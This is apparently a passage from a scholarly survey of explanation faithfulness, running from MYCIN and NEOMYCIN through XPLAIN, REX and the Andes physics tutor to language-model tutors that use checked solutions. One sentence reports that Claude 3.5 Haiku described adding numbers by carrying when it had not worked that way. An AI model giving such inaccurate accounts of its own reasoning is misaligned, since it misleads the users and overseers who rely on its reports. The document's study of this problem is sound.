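In 1981, Clancey and Reed Letsinger described NEOMYCIN, a new version of MYCIN that made structure and strategy explicit. Its designers drew on interviews with Tim Beckett, a physician who taught method unusually clearly, and on recordings of his classes. When one student went straight to asking whether gargling helped, Beckett told the student to start with a few general questions before specific ones.

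The new program stored such advice as metarules, rules about how to use other rules. Randall Davis, who built MYCIN's explanation facility, had already written metarules, but they mixed strategy with medicine. One, for a pelvic abscess, favoured trying rules that mention one group of bacteria before those that mention another. The metarule did not contain the principle behind this order, which was to consider common causes first, so it had the same fault as the tetracycline rule.

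NEOMYCIN's metarules contained no medical terms. One reads, "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up "unusual causes" in its separate store of medical facts, finds organisms such as *Listeria* and investigates them. By 1986, NEOMYCIN had 75 metarules, grouped into 29 tasks, which controlled every question it asked and every inference it drew.

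A user who typed WHY could now get an answer about strategy. When NEOMYCIN asked about seizures, its record showed that it was testing the hypothesis of meningitis and which metarule had selected that hypothesis. The explanation program mentioned a task when the task moved attention to something new, such as from a list of possible diseases to a single one, and skipped tasks that only applied rules.

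These explanations were faithful because the solver now used the strategy they described. A better text generator attached to the old MYCIN could have described the program as forming and testing hypotheses, but this would have been false, since Clancey notes that "the very idea of a hypothesis is foreign to MYCIN". The designers had to change how the program solved problems before it could truthfully explain a strategy that a student might use.

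HERACLES kept NEOMYCIN's diagnostic procedure and let designers supply knowledge from another field. Clancey and Tim Thompson used it to build CASTER, which diagnosed faults in iron castings. This reuse outside medicine is good evidence that NEOMYCIN really did separate strategy from facts, but it doesn't show that students learned more from that separation.

In his account of NEOMYCIN, Clancey reports that Beckett's best student followed the procedure Beckett taught, but he describes no trial comparing NEOMYCIN's explanations with MYCIN's. Researchers did measure how much students learned from later tutoring programs in physics, algebra and troubleshooting.

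The redesign also left some reasons out. Clancey points out that NEOMYCIN's metarules examined related diseases at the same level before subtypes, but this preference was implicit in the order of the rules. None of the systems in that 1983 comparison, which included NEOMYCIN, represented the support for its rules, so the reason for avoiding tetracycline was still missing. "There is apparently no end to this criticism," Clancey wrote in 1986, after finding that the metarules used unrelated variable names for hypotheses and that the explanation program needed to know these variables stood for the same kind of thing.

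### Clancey's later criticism of glass-box design

Clancey (1993), in *Guidon-Manage Revisited*, questioned the idea behind all these programs, that designers could make a system transparent by exposing its workings. A person needed medical training and a sense of the setting where doctors would use NEOMYCIN to understand its explanations, however accurately those explanations described the program. Clancey concluded that transparency is a relation between a program and a community of people.

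By then, neither MYCIN nor any program that Clancey had worked on was in routine use. The team had once visited the medical school library to see whether a computer would fit there, but it had given almost no thought to when students would use the tutor or what else they needed. The lack of routine use weakens any claim that the explanations succeeded in practice, although a program can go unused for reasons unrelated to its explanations, such as the cost of the computers.

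Clancey suggested that explanation might work better as a conversation among people using the program together. A student who could not follow one of NEOMYCIN's statements might have a colleague who could explain it. Two teams of students had already worked in a similar way with a version of SOPHIE in 1976, setting faults in circuits and debugging them. Clancey suspected that this version had little influence on later tutors because researchers then were more interested in automating the teacher's side of the dialogue.

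## XPLAIN and REX: two early answers to how closely an explanation should follow the solution

MYCIN could print the rule it had applied but not the medical reason for the rule, because that reason was not part of the program. William Swartout's XPLAIN addressed this by generating a medical program and recording the reasons for each step as it did so. REX, by Michael Wick and William Thompson, left the solver unchanged and built a separate argument for the solver's conclusion afterwards. The two designs differ in how far they let an explanation depart from the solver's own steps.

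### The Digitalis Advisor

XPLAIN grew out of the Digitalis Advisor, a program developed at MIT in the 1970s. Digitalis drugs strengthen the heartbeat, but a toxic dose is not much larger than a useful one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to them. The Advisor therefore lowered the dose when it found a risk factor, such as too much calcium in the blood.

The program generated explanations by translating its code into English. For the calcium check, it reported that if the level was above 10, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons. The explanation was faithful, but the list was only bookkeeping, and the reason calcium mattered was missing.

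*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes informal trials from the spring of 1979, in which medical students and fellows ran the Advisor and asked questions aloud for Swartout to answer. Some asked how the program had calculated a figure, which translated code can explain, but others asked for the reason behind a recommendation, which the translated code did not contain. For example, one asked why the program was temporarily reducing a dose. The answer was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

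### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

XPLAIN's program writer generated a new version of the Advisor from two stores of knowledge. The domain model held medical facts, such as that high calcium and low potassium both increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm. The domain principles were general methods of treatment. One principle, which applied to any drug, was to lower the dose for patients with a finding that can cause the same dangerous change as a higher dose.

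The program writer used this principle as follows:

1. It began with the goal of administering digitalis and divided it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity.
2. It searched the domain model for findings that fitted the principle. High calcium and low potassium both did, because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation and so can digitalis.
3. It wrote an instruction for each finding, such as "if calcium is high, reduce the dose".
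4. It worked out what to do for a patient with both findings. After checking that neither finding causes the other and that their effects add up, it arranged for the program to make both reductions in turn.

The finished program could run without this reasoning. For one patient, it found that a calcium level of 13 exceeded the threshold of 11, multiplied the dose of 0.25 by 0.8, and got 0.20. But the program writer had saved a record of its steps, which the explainer could read. When a user asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN replied that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so the program reduces the dose when potassium is low.

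The explanation is faithful to how the program came to reduce the dose, even though the running program never used the concept of automaticity. If someone had deleted the link between potassium and automaticity from the domain model and run the program writer again, the instruction about potassium would have disappeared. By contrast, deleting a note that an expert had attached to a finished rule would leave the rule unchanged. Swartout points out that programmers can change code and prewritten text independently, so the two can stop matching.

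XPLAIN's designers also labelled some steps as interesting only to programmers, and the program deliberately left these out of its explanations for physicians. A physician who wanted to know why the program asked about a certain abnormal rhythm learned that the rhythm is a highly specific sign of digitalis toxicity. With the label switched off, the explanation started at a lower level and described how the program records 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is absent, a detail few physicians would need.

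More seriously, XPLAIN could not explain the checks in the fourth step, even though whether two risks add up is a medical question. Swartout acknowledged that physicians should be able to ask about it. The new Advisor also had no routines yet for judging whether the drug was helping the patient.

### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout and colleagues at the University of Southern California developed XPLAIN's approach into a general framework called Explainable Expert Systems. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris illustrates the framework with the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggested improvements to the style of Lisp programs. In one dialogue, the advisor recommends replacing the instruction *setq* with *setf*. When the user asks why, it answers that the replacement serves its goal of making the program easier to maintain. When the user asks why again, it explains that such replacements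 substitute a more general instruction, and that *setf* can assign values to more kinds of storage location than *setq*.

The second answer came from a recorded step in the design. The program writer had the goal of applying changes that improve maintainability, but no method matched that goal. It therefore looked up the definition of such changes and restated the goal as applying changes that replace an instruction with a more general one. It could then list the individual changes, including the replacement of *setq* with *setf*.

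Paris concedes that some programmers may not think *setf* makes a program easier to maintain. A faithful explanation helps them see where they disagree with the system, because it reveals that the system equates generality with ease of maintenance. They would not have learned this if a separate explainer had supplied a better argument for *setf*.

*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists fidelity first among nine requirements. Moore and Paris argue that users can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the explainer must build its text from the same knowledge the solver uses. Their explainer could still choose what to include, using a model of what the user already knew, and it could rephrase an explanation or add an example if the user replied "Huh?"

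This approach required developers to write down abstract knowledge about strategy and design that seemed unnecessary for solving the problem. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues observed in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) that builders of expert systems had not been eager to adopt such frameworks.

### REX and the line of explanation

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) started from the complaint that existing explanations were little more than traces and suited the engineers who maintained a system better than its users. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) extends the complaint to XPLAIN, calling its explanations excellent but best suited to engineers.

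Wick distinguishes the line of reasoning, the steps the solver followed, from the line of explanation, the steps the reader sees. In a traditional system, the line of explanation is an edited version of the line of reasoning. REX allowed the two to differ. Cécile Paris had written about this distinction with Wick and Thompson in 1988, three years before she and Johanna Moore argued for fidelity.

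With REX, the expert system first solved the problem in its usual way. REX then searched its own store of knowledge, mainly about causes and effects, for a path from the input data to the expert system's conclusion. Wick describes this as finding plausible connections between observed elements of the expert system's reasoning. Some of the expert system's intermediate findings could therefore appear in the explanation, but REX supplied the links between them.

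If someone had attached an explainer of this kind to the old Digitalis Advisor, the explanation for a patient with high calcium would keep the calcium reading and the reduced dose. It could drop the bookkeeping and replace the unexplained factor of 0.75 with the causal path through automaticity. The result might read much like XPLAIN's explanation, but the reason would not have come from the Advisor's code.

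Another of the Advisor's risk factors, myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, illustrates the risk. The old program treated myxedema as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, so it applied a reduction factor of 0.67. While building XPLAIN, Swartout realised that myxedema did not meet the requirement that the risks be additive. According to the medical literature, myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. The program should therefore have accounted for myxedema when calculating excretion.

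A separate explainer with good medical knowledge could have justified the old program's lower dose by citing slower excretion. Each medical statement would have been true, and a physician would probably have found the explanation convincing. But the program had not used that reasoning to choose the dose, and the explanation would have hidden a mistake in its design.

### Arguments for reconstruction

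Wick's main argument is that human experts do the same thing. People remember only some of the steps they took to solve a problem, so when someone asks for an explanation, they fill in the gaps from other knowledge, such as textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom may be partly why human explanations are so good.

That is a reason to expect reconstructed explanations to be clear, but not to expect them to be accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but that wasn't how it had added them.

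A stronger argument is that the best method for solving a problem may be one that users cannot follow. Wick proposes that the explainer could then substitute a simpler method, so designers would not have to choose a solver based on how well it explains itself. SOPHIE's circuit simulator had this difficulty, since its equations were of little use to a student learning to find faults. A faithful trace of such a solver may help a student less than a good argument from another source.

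Even Swartout saw some value in explanations that depart from the truth. The newest Digitalis Advisor reduced the dose gradually as potassium fell, whereas an earlier version reduced it by a fixed amount whenever potassium was below a threshold. Swartout suggested that a future system might first describe the simpler threshold method, as a teacher's "white lie", and then use a record of the differences to explain what the program actually did. Wick's proposal for a substitute method does not include this later correction.

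Wick also argues that reconstruction could catch errors. If an expert system has learned rules from experience, an explainer that tries to justify them independently might find exceptions that the learning process missed. A conclusion that several methods support might also deserve more confidence.

How much a convincing explanation should raise a user's trust in an answer depends on how easily the explainer can justify a wrong conclusion. Suppose a solver gets 80 cases out of 100 right, and the explainer finds a convincing argument for 95 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. It will then produce 88 explanations, 12 of them for wrong answers. Seeing a convincing explanation should therefore lower a user's estimate of the chance of error only from 20 percent to about 14 percent. Failure to find an explanation is a useful warning in this example, because 8 of the 12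 answers the explainer cannot justify are wrong.

### Arguments against it

An explainer that starts from the conclusion and looks for support is unlikely to expose bad reasoning behind it. The myxedema error was found because XPLAIN's program writer had to derive the instruction from medical facts and could not. Swartout also considered a tool that would infer the principles behind a finished program from its code, but objected that more than one set of principles might fit the same code. REX faced a similar ambiguity, because several causal paths can connect the same data to the same conclusion, and not all of them match what the solver did.

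REX also drew a practical objection from Barzilay and colleagues, who point out that it had to repeat much of the solver's work, such as finding causal chains. Engineers also have to update two stores of knowledge about the same subject, and if they correct only one, the explanations may no longer match the solver.

Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, would accept a partial departure from the trace. They thought that even an artificially constructed tree of reasons could be very useful, though they noted that, on Wick and Thompson's view, such a tree might not reflect the solver's reasoning at all. They wanted the tree to convey at least a "feeling" for the structure of the problem and how the solver had searched for an answer.

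Part of the disagreement is about what the user is asking. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, distinguishes explanation as a form of problem solving from the explanation of a reasoning process. A reconstructed argument can work well when a physician asks why a patient with myxedema should receive less digitalis, because that question is about the disease. But a physician who asks why the program lowered the dose may be deciding whether to trust it with the next patient, and needs to know what the program did.

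As with the algebra tutor, whether a reconstructed explanation is truthful depends on its wording. It would be true to write that patients with myxedema excrete digitalis slowly, but not that the old program lowered the dose for that reason.

### A second record for the explainer

Barzilay and colleagues tried to avoid both the burden that Explainable Expert Systems placed on developers and REX's repeated reasoning. Their Security Assistant helped software engineers protect computer systems. As it solved a problem, the assistant also filled in a second record designed only for explanation. The team based the record's form on a small collection of explanations showing how an expert would describe the assistant's reasoning to non-experts.

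The explainer took its reasons from the solver instead of searching for its own. In one example, it explained that certain security measures at a site prevent illegal local login. Illegal login may allow illegal access, which may let someone modify a data file directly and so substitute false data. The solver had worked back along this chain to find a defence, and the explanation presented the same links.

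The simpler record still lost information. In the solver, the relation "prevents" had five parts: the defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it does so, and the kinds of damage that would negate the defence. In the explainer's record, the relation had only two parts, a defence and a type of damage. The shorter version produces a readable sentence but omits what would make the defence fail, which an engineer might well want to know.

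### Little evidence from users

Researchers on both sides relied mostly on example explanations as evidence. Swartout ran trials with medical students and fellows before XPLAIN, but did not formally analyse the transcripts. The claim that XPLAIN's explanations were better is based on comparing its output with the old Advisor's. In the 1983 paper, Swartout reports no test of whether physicians understood the new explanations better or noticed more errors. In a 1994 article, Wick credits reconstruction with improving explanations but gives no results from users.

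Wick recalls heated arguments at workshops in 1988 and 1990 over whether explanation was a primary task, on the same level as solving the problem. By a 1993 workshop, most participants agreed that it was. They also concluded that, for some users, reconstruction could answer questions such as "why not?" and "what if?" without consulting the solver's method.

None of these accounts describes an experiment that gave users the same conclusions with both trace-based and reconstructed explanations. Such an experiment would need to include wrong conclusions, so that researchers could count how many the users caught with each kind of explanation.

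## Physics, algebra and troubleshooting tutors that compute the solution before giving hints

Tutoring programs built after GUIDON kept its separation of problem solving from teaching. Some were used in ordinary classrooms, where researchers could measure how much students learned. The accounts of GUIDON and XPLAIN do not include such measurements.

### The four parts of a tutor

*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) lists the four parts by which researchers defined an intelligent tutoring system for many years. The domain model, which is the solver here, holds the concepts and rules that experts use to solve problems. The student model estimates what the student knows. The teaching module, which is the explainer here, chooses what to do next, such as whether to give a hint. The fourth part is the interface the student works through.

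The software compares the student's latest step with the expected steps from the domain model, and the teaching module then picks a hint that addresses the difference. The software has a complete record of its own reasoning steps, but it has to infer the student's from what the student types or draws.

The student model matters most when the tutor also chooses the problems. Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs best known for teaching algebra, use a statistical model to estimate which skills a student has mastered and keep setting problems until the student has mastered them all, as *multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026) describes. The first version of Andes, a physics tutor that the US Naval Academy used for homework, also had a student model, which proved accurate. But the instructors chose the homework, so the model's estimates were of little use, and the designers dropped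 them from the second version.

### A car on a driveway

In *The Andes Physics Tutoring System*, VanLehn, Lynch and colleagues describe a problem in which a 2,000-kilogram car starts from rest and rolls 20 metres down a 20-degree driveway. The student has to find its final speed.

The physics tutor Andes solved each problem before any student saw it. Its 550 physics rules included textbook principles, such as Newton's second law, and minor ones that textbooks often leave unstated. The solver started from the quantity to be found and looked for a principle that contained it. It then applied that principle, added any new unknowns to its list and repeated the search until no unknowns were left. It found every solution its rules allowed in this way.

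The car problem has two solutions. One uses Newton's second law to find the acceleration along the slope (9.8 × sin 20°, or about 3.35 metres per second squared), then uses the formula v² = 2ad to find the speed. The other equates the potential energy the car loses with the kinetic energy it gains. Both give a speed of about 11.6 metres per second. Andes stored the steps of both solutions and the final value of every variable in a file called a solution graph.

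Suppose a student now writes that the part of the car's weight acting along the slope is −F cos 20°, where F is the weight. Andes responds in this way:

1. It substitutes the stored values into the equation. The weight is 19,600 newtons, so the student's formula gives about −18,418. The stored value is −6,704. The two sides don't balance, and the equation turns red.
2. If the student asks what is wrong, Andes runs a set of error handlers, small routines that each make one typical correction and test the result. One replaces the cosine with a sine. The equation now balances, so Andes uses the hints attached to that handler.
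3. The first hint is "Check your trigonometry." If the student asks for more, the second gives a general formula for the component of a vector along an axis, and the third is "Replace cos(20 deg) with sin(20 deg)."

Designers call these a pointing hint, a teaching hint and a bottom-out hint. People wrote the text in advance, sometimes leaving blanks for the name of a vector or an equation, which the program fills in from the current problem. Such a hint can't contain an invented step. It can be wrong only if a rule is wrong, or if the program picks the wrong template or fills a blank incorrectly.

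Andes found the mistake by swapping one function for another and comparing numbers, whereas its teaching hint explains how to project a vector. The hint isn't misleading because, like "subtract 7 from both sides" in the opening algebra example, it isn't presented as an account of how the program worked.

### Hints about the next step

A student who is stuck can instead ask what to do next, and Andes uses the solver's plan directly to answer. It searches the solution graph in order for the first step that the student hasn't done. Where the solutions diverge, it follows the one that the student has got furthest with. For the car problem, Andes first asks which quantity the student needs to find and which principle contains it, then gives hints for the first missing step in applying that principle.

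When the solution needs a second principle, however, Andes tells the student to apply it without saying why. An earlier version explained that the equations so far leave the acceleration unknown, so the student needs a principle that contains acceleration. The solver had chosen the principle in the same way. The designers cut the explanation because the instructors preferred a shorter exchange.

MYCIN's explanations lacked strategy because its rules did not contain any. Andes's solver did contain the strategy, but it was deliberately left out of some hints because instructors thought that students at that stage might not need it. That may well have been the right decision for teaching, but a better solver would not have closed the resulting gap between trace and explanation.

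### Where false feedback came from

The solver's record was rarely the problem. Most of the trouble came from working out what the student had done or meant.

Students often combine steps. One might write the weight component as −mg sin 20°, which merges two entries in the solution graph, the projection of the weight onto the slope and the law that weight equals mass times g. Andes has to mark both as done, or it will give a hint about a step the student has already taken. The first version listed every possible algebraic combination in advance, which became impractical as problems grew. Joel Shapiro, a physicist on the team, found a better method that represents each equation as a vector of its partial derivatives at the solution. If a weighted sum of the vectors for some stored equations equals the vector for the student's equation, the student's equation combines those steps. In this case,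 the student's vector is the projection vector minus 0.342 times the weight-law vector.

Checking equations by their numbers can accept a wrong equation. For example, if a car starts from rest, its initial speed is zero, so a student who adds the square of that speed instead of subtracting it will still see the tutor mark the equation green for correct. Shapiro found only one such error among 5,766 solutions that students entered in the autumn of 2001.

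Guessing the student's intention caused much more difficulty. When an equation was wrong, the first version of Andes searched for the correct equation that looked most like it. If a student wrote the weight as −mg, Andes reported a sign error and told the student to change it to +mg. Students made the change and watched the equation turn green, but had no idea what it meant. The first version also tried to infer each student's plan before suggesting a next step. The designers asked three instructors to write the hints they would have given on 40 occasions when students had requested such help. The instructors agreed with one another on 21 of them, and Andes's hints matched theirs on only 3 of those 21.

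The instructors had noticed that students who asked for help usually had no coherent plan for the program to recognise, so the second version gives hints from its own plan. The designers include an error handler only when they are confident it will almost always be right. Otherwise, the program asks the student which principle the equation was supposed to express. Human tutors don't seem to be much better at diagnosis. In a later chapter, *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn concludes that they rarely know what misconceptions their students hold and rarely ask questions that would reveal them.

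### Solvers that imitate students, and tutors that don't solve

*Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reports that the developers first modeled how students solved problems in algebra, geometry and the programming language Lisp, then built the tutors around those models. The models can include mistaken steps as well as correct ones.

The interface also helps a Cognitive Tutor identify what a student is trying to enter, because almost every box has a particular goal. For example, a form for solving 3x + 7 = 22 might have two blanks, "3x = __" and "x = __". A student who types 29 in the first blank has probably added 7 instead of subtracting it, and a tutor with a rule for that mistake can address it directly. However, the form prevents students from dividing by 3 first, which is also valid. Andes accepts any equation that is true of the problem, which makes incorrect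 equations harder to interpret.

Constraint-based tutors have no problem solver. People supply a solution to each problem, and the program has general constraints that any correct work must satisfy. For the equation above, one constraint might be that every new line must hold when x is 5. The line 3x = 29 violates it, and the tutor can explain why without deriving anything.

This is close to having an answer key, and Andes corrects errors in much the same way. VanLehn and colleagues point out that its error handlers need only the final values and a list of the relevant quantities, which a person could have typed in. The tutor needs the derivation when it has to suggest what to do next.

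### What students learned from Andes

The Naval Academy evaluated Andes every autumn from 1999 to 2003. Some sections of the introductory physics course did their homework on Andes and others did similar problems on paper, but all used the same textbook and exams. The results are effect sizes, calculated by dividing the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread.

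Andes students did better every year on exams held during the term. The effect size was 0.21 in 1999, when the program had few problems and some bugs, and 0.61 over the next four years combined. On the 2003 final exam it was 0.25, after the researchers adjusted for students' majors and grade averages. About 30 percent of that exam covered topics that Andes did not yet teach.

It's hard to credit these gains to the hints. Examiners scored the parts of each answer separately in exams during the term, and the average effect was 1.21 for drawings and 0.69 for defining variables, but 0.11 for equations and −0.08 for final answers. The Andes interface required students to draw vectors and define variables before using them, so the two large gains were in habits it enforced regardless of what the hints contained. Andes instructors also handed back incomplete homework, which the other instructors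 probably didn't do. The researchers didn't assign students to sections at random, and members of the design team taught the Andes sections. VanLehn and colleagues concede that they can't credit the gains to any single feature without further experiments.

### Reviews of many tutors

Kurt VanLehn, who led the Andes project, published a review in 2011 that sorted tutors by how often they interact with the student. Answer-based tutors respond only to the final answer. Step-based tutors, such as Andes, give feedback and hints on each step, and substep-based tutors can also discuss the reasoning behind a step. "No tutoring" meant teaching the same content without a tutor, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013) quotes. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, sets out the average effects:

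| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect | Statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based vs. no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based vs. no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based vs. no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human vs. no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based vs. answer-based | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based vs. step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human vs. step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |

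In VanLehn's figures, human tutors were barely ahead of step-based tutoring programs, although they had commonly been believed to raise scores by two standard deviations, far more than any program. Tutoring programs that respond to each step seemed to help a good deal more than those that respond only to answers, but only two studies compared them directly. Substep tutors, which also discuss the reasoning behind each step, added little or nothing, even though they could explain the most.

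Later reviews disagree about the size of the benefit. Kulik and Fletcher found a median effect of 0.66 across 50 evaluations, enough to move an average student to the 75th percentile. They also report average effects of 0.43 from a 2014 review by Ma and colleagues and about 0.05 from a 2013 review of school mathematics by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper. Part of the spread arises because effects depended heavily on whether evaluators wrote their own tests or used standardised ones. An influential 1997 study of the algebra tutor found effects of 1.2 and 0.7 on the researchers' own tests and 0.3 on standardised ones, though its students also had a new curriculum. In a large American study of Cognitive Tutors, Pane and colleagues found only limited evidence of an advantage over conventional teaching, but du Boulay (2016) notes that the study did not strongly control how classrooms used the tutors.

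Kulik and Fletcher excluded studies whose control group read material taken from the tutor's own sessions, because those students had not received conventional teaching. This exclusion is relevant to how useful the text itself is. The tutors' advantage was small in six evaluations with unconventional control groups.

No study in these reviews compared a tutor that had a separate solver with one that solved and explained in a single process. The control groups worked on paper, with a teacher or with a simpler program. The effect sizes also did not measure whether hints matched the solver's steps.

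### One troubleshooting engine, three ways of writing

*Aggregation improves learning* (Di Eugenio, Fossati and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that kept the solver fixed and changed only the explainer. It used DIAG, a program that taught students to find faults in complex equipment, in this case a home heating system. Students read gauges and other indicators on a simulated furnace, asked DIAG for advice and replaced the parts they suspected. Each of the 75 science and engineering students used one of three versions. In all three, the same engine chose the facts relevant to a student's question, but each version used a different program to turn those facts into English.

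Suppose a student asks about an abnormal reading from the burner. The original version lists seven parts, with a sentence on whether each part always, sometimes or never causes that reading when it fails. The second version groups the parts by location and by how likely they are to be the cause. The third reports that the combustion is abnormal and advises the student to "check the units along the path of the oil and the burner motor."

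| | Original | Grouped by location and likelihood | Grouped by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test after the lesson | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Correctness in recalling which parts they replaced | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Average seconds reading advice about an indicator | 8 | 14 | 2 |

Students learned the most from the third version, and the difference in test scores was statistically significant. In an earlier DIAG experiment, simpler changes to the language had produced mixed results (Di Eugenio and Trolio, *Can simple Natural Language Generation improve Intelligent Tutoring Systems?*).

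The third version also left out the most. According to the engine's facts, the system control module sometimes causes the abnormal reading, but the third version did not mention the module. If the module had been the broken part, a student following the advice would have started in the wrong place. When a student suspected the water pump, the original version called it "a very poor suspect" and cited three readings that counted against it. The third called it "a poor suspect" and cited only one of those readings.

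These omissions were deliberate. The designers had studied 23 sessions in which human tutors answered students' questions with DIAG's facts in front of them, and the tutors never mentioned parts that were unlikely to be at fault. To avoid overstatement, the program used a group name such as "electrical devices" only if at least half of the group's parts were relevant, and wrote "some of" unless all of them were.

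So students learned the most from the version that reproduced the least of the solver's record. But this third version was also more directive, and it described the furnace itself ("the combustion is abnormal") where the others described the indicator. On the test, students had to name the furnace's main subsystems and explain what certain parts do, which advice organised by function would help with. They did not have to explain why DIAG treated one part as suspect and not another. The three problems could be solved with three correct replacements, but students who used the third version replaced about 11 parts, compared with about 9 for those who used the original. That difference wasn't significant, but it gives no sign that the third version made students better at diagnosis.

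Students noticed the trade-off when they compared samples of the second and third versions on paper. Those who preferred the third more often called it natural, while those who preferred the second more often said it had more content.

### Skipping to the last hint

A hint sequence can contain a good explanation that the student never reads. VanLehn and colleagues cite Aleven and Koedinger (2000), who found that students often click quickly through the hints and read only the final, bottom-out hint. In the driveway problem, such a student learns to replace a cosine with a sine but misses the formula that shows why.

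Andes deducted points for each bottom-out hint because its designers believed that students who skip ahead to it tend to care about their scores. They also considered a 20-second delay before that hint, which had reduced skipping ahead in a calculus tutor. Any such measure might discourage students who really need the help. There was little research to guide the choice. As late as 2014, Ranganathan, VanLehn and van de Sande knew of only one earlier study of how students react to a computer tutor (*What Do Students Do When Using a Step-Based Tutoring System?*).

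The designers' other remedy was to put a short reason in the last hint wherever it would fit. In an earlier study without Andes, a student corrected the direction of a normal force by copying the angle from a textbook example, then said, "I wonder why they call this a normal force." "Normal" here means perpendicular. When an Andes student makes a similar mistake with the car, the last hint gives the correct angle, 110 degrees, and adds in the same sentence that the force is perpendicular to the driveway.

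## Language-model tutors supplied with a checked solution

Template hints like those in Andes can't contain an invented step, but people have to write a template for every kind of mistake. A language model can reply to whatever the student types. This makes little difference for an easy step. In an example from *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), a logic tutor's template hint is to click on "I ∧ F" and apply the Simplification rule to derive F, and the language model's hint is "Derive F using Simp on line 2." The language model has an advantage when a student writes several lines of mistaken reasoning that no template covers.

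But being able to solve a problem doesn't make a language model a good tutor. One weakness is judging other people's work. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) asked models whether solutions to school maths problems were right. They scored the models' detection of wrong solutions from 0 to 1, with deductions both for missing wrong solutions and for flagging right ones. Llama 3 70B scored 0.58 with only the problem and the student's work, and 0.87 with a reference solution as well.

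Models also tend to give the answer away. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had models tutor a simulated student on 500 maths problems. GPT-4o revealed the solution in 35 percent of conversations and Qwen2.5-72B in 61 percent. The much smaller 7B version of Qwen2.5, a weaker solver, revealed it about half as often as the 72B version.

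Designers responded by again splitting the work between a component that checks the mathematics or supplies the solution and a language model that writes to the student. The model's text is mostly about the student's work, so the main question is whether it accurately reflects both the checked solution and what the student wrote.

### Diagnosing the error before replying

Human tutors tend to work out what went wrong before they decide what to say, whereas a language model usually does both at once. Daheim and colleagues gave the two jobs to separate stages:

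1. A verifier reads the problem, the student's solution and, if there is one, a reference solution. It writes a short description of the student's first error.
2. A generator reads that description along with the problem and the conversation, and writes the reply.

Experienced teachers marked the first wrong step in a dataset of 1,002 solutions to 612 problems. The wrong solutions came from GPT-3.5 imitating students, because real students' work is sensitive data. With a reference solution, GPT-3.5 could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly (0.97), a task that may require little more than comparing final answers. Finding the first wrong step was harder, and the best model scored only 0.70 even with the reference solution.

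In one conversation, a café serves two eggs and twice as many bacon strips on each plate, and the student must work out how many strips 14 plates need, which is 56. The student adds the eggs to the bacon, gets six strips per plate and answers 84. Without a separate diagnosis, GPT-3.5 replied that the student had made a small mistake, but then confirmed both the six strips and the 84, and added "Great effort!" When given the verifier's description, it replied that each plate has two eggs and four strips, and asked the student to recalculate the total.

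Teachers rated replies to 40 such conversations without knowing which system had written them. GPT-3.5 wrote all the replies in this table except the human teacher's:

| What the generator received | Identifies the root cause | Factually correct | Gives a usable next step without the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate diagnosis | 30% | 37.5% | 30% |
| A broad error category, such as "careless" | 27.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
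| A description of the error | 57.5% | 62.5% | 45% |
| The student's steps matched against a reference solution | 57.5% | 60% | 27.5% |
| (Human teacher's reply) | 35% | 45% | 42.5% |

This experiment directly compares a split tutor with an unsplit one, and the split tutor did much better when the diagnosis was specific. But the raters often disagreed, and the human teacher's low score suggests that the ratings measured more than truth. In the bacon conversation, for example, the human teacher set a simpler problem about cats and dogs, which contains no false statement but doesn't point to the mistake. The unsplit tutor also did not write out a diagnosis before replying, so the experiment can't show whether a single model that wrote a diagnosis and replied in the same pass would do as well.

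The verifier's error descriptions were often wrong. Teachers judged 71 percent of them correct for GPT-3.5 and 82 percent for Llama 3 70B. When Llama 3 also wrote the replies, 71 percent of them were correct if the description was right and 33 percent if it was wrong, so the verifier's mistakes can reach the student.

GPT-3.5's replies, however, were correct 62.5 percent of the time whether or not the diagnosis was correct, well above the 37.5 percent without a diagnosis. Even a diagnosis that identified the wrong step may have helped by indicating to the generator that the answer was wrong. These percentages are rough because they come from splitting 40 conversations into smaller groups.

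This 2024 experiment used models that are now several generations old, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Later projects still separated problem solving from explanation but used different checkers.

### Proof checkers and circuit simulators

*LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fallible verifier with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model translates the student's proof into Lean's language one step at a time, and Lean checks each step. If a step fails, the tutor searches for a next step that leads to a complete proof. The language model then writes feedback based on the translated proof, Lean's error message and the step the tutor found.

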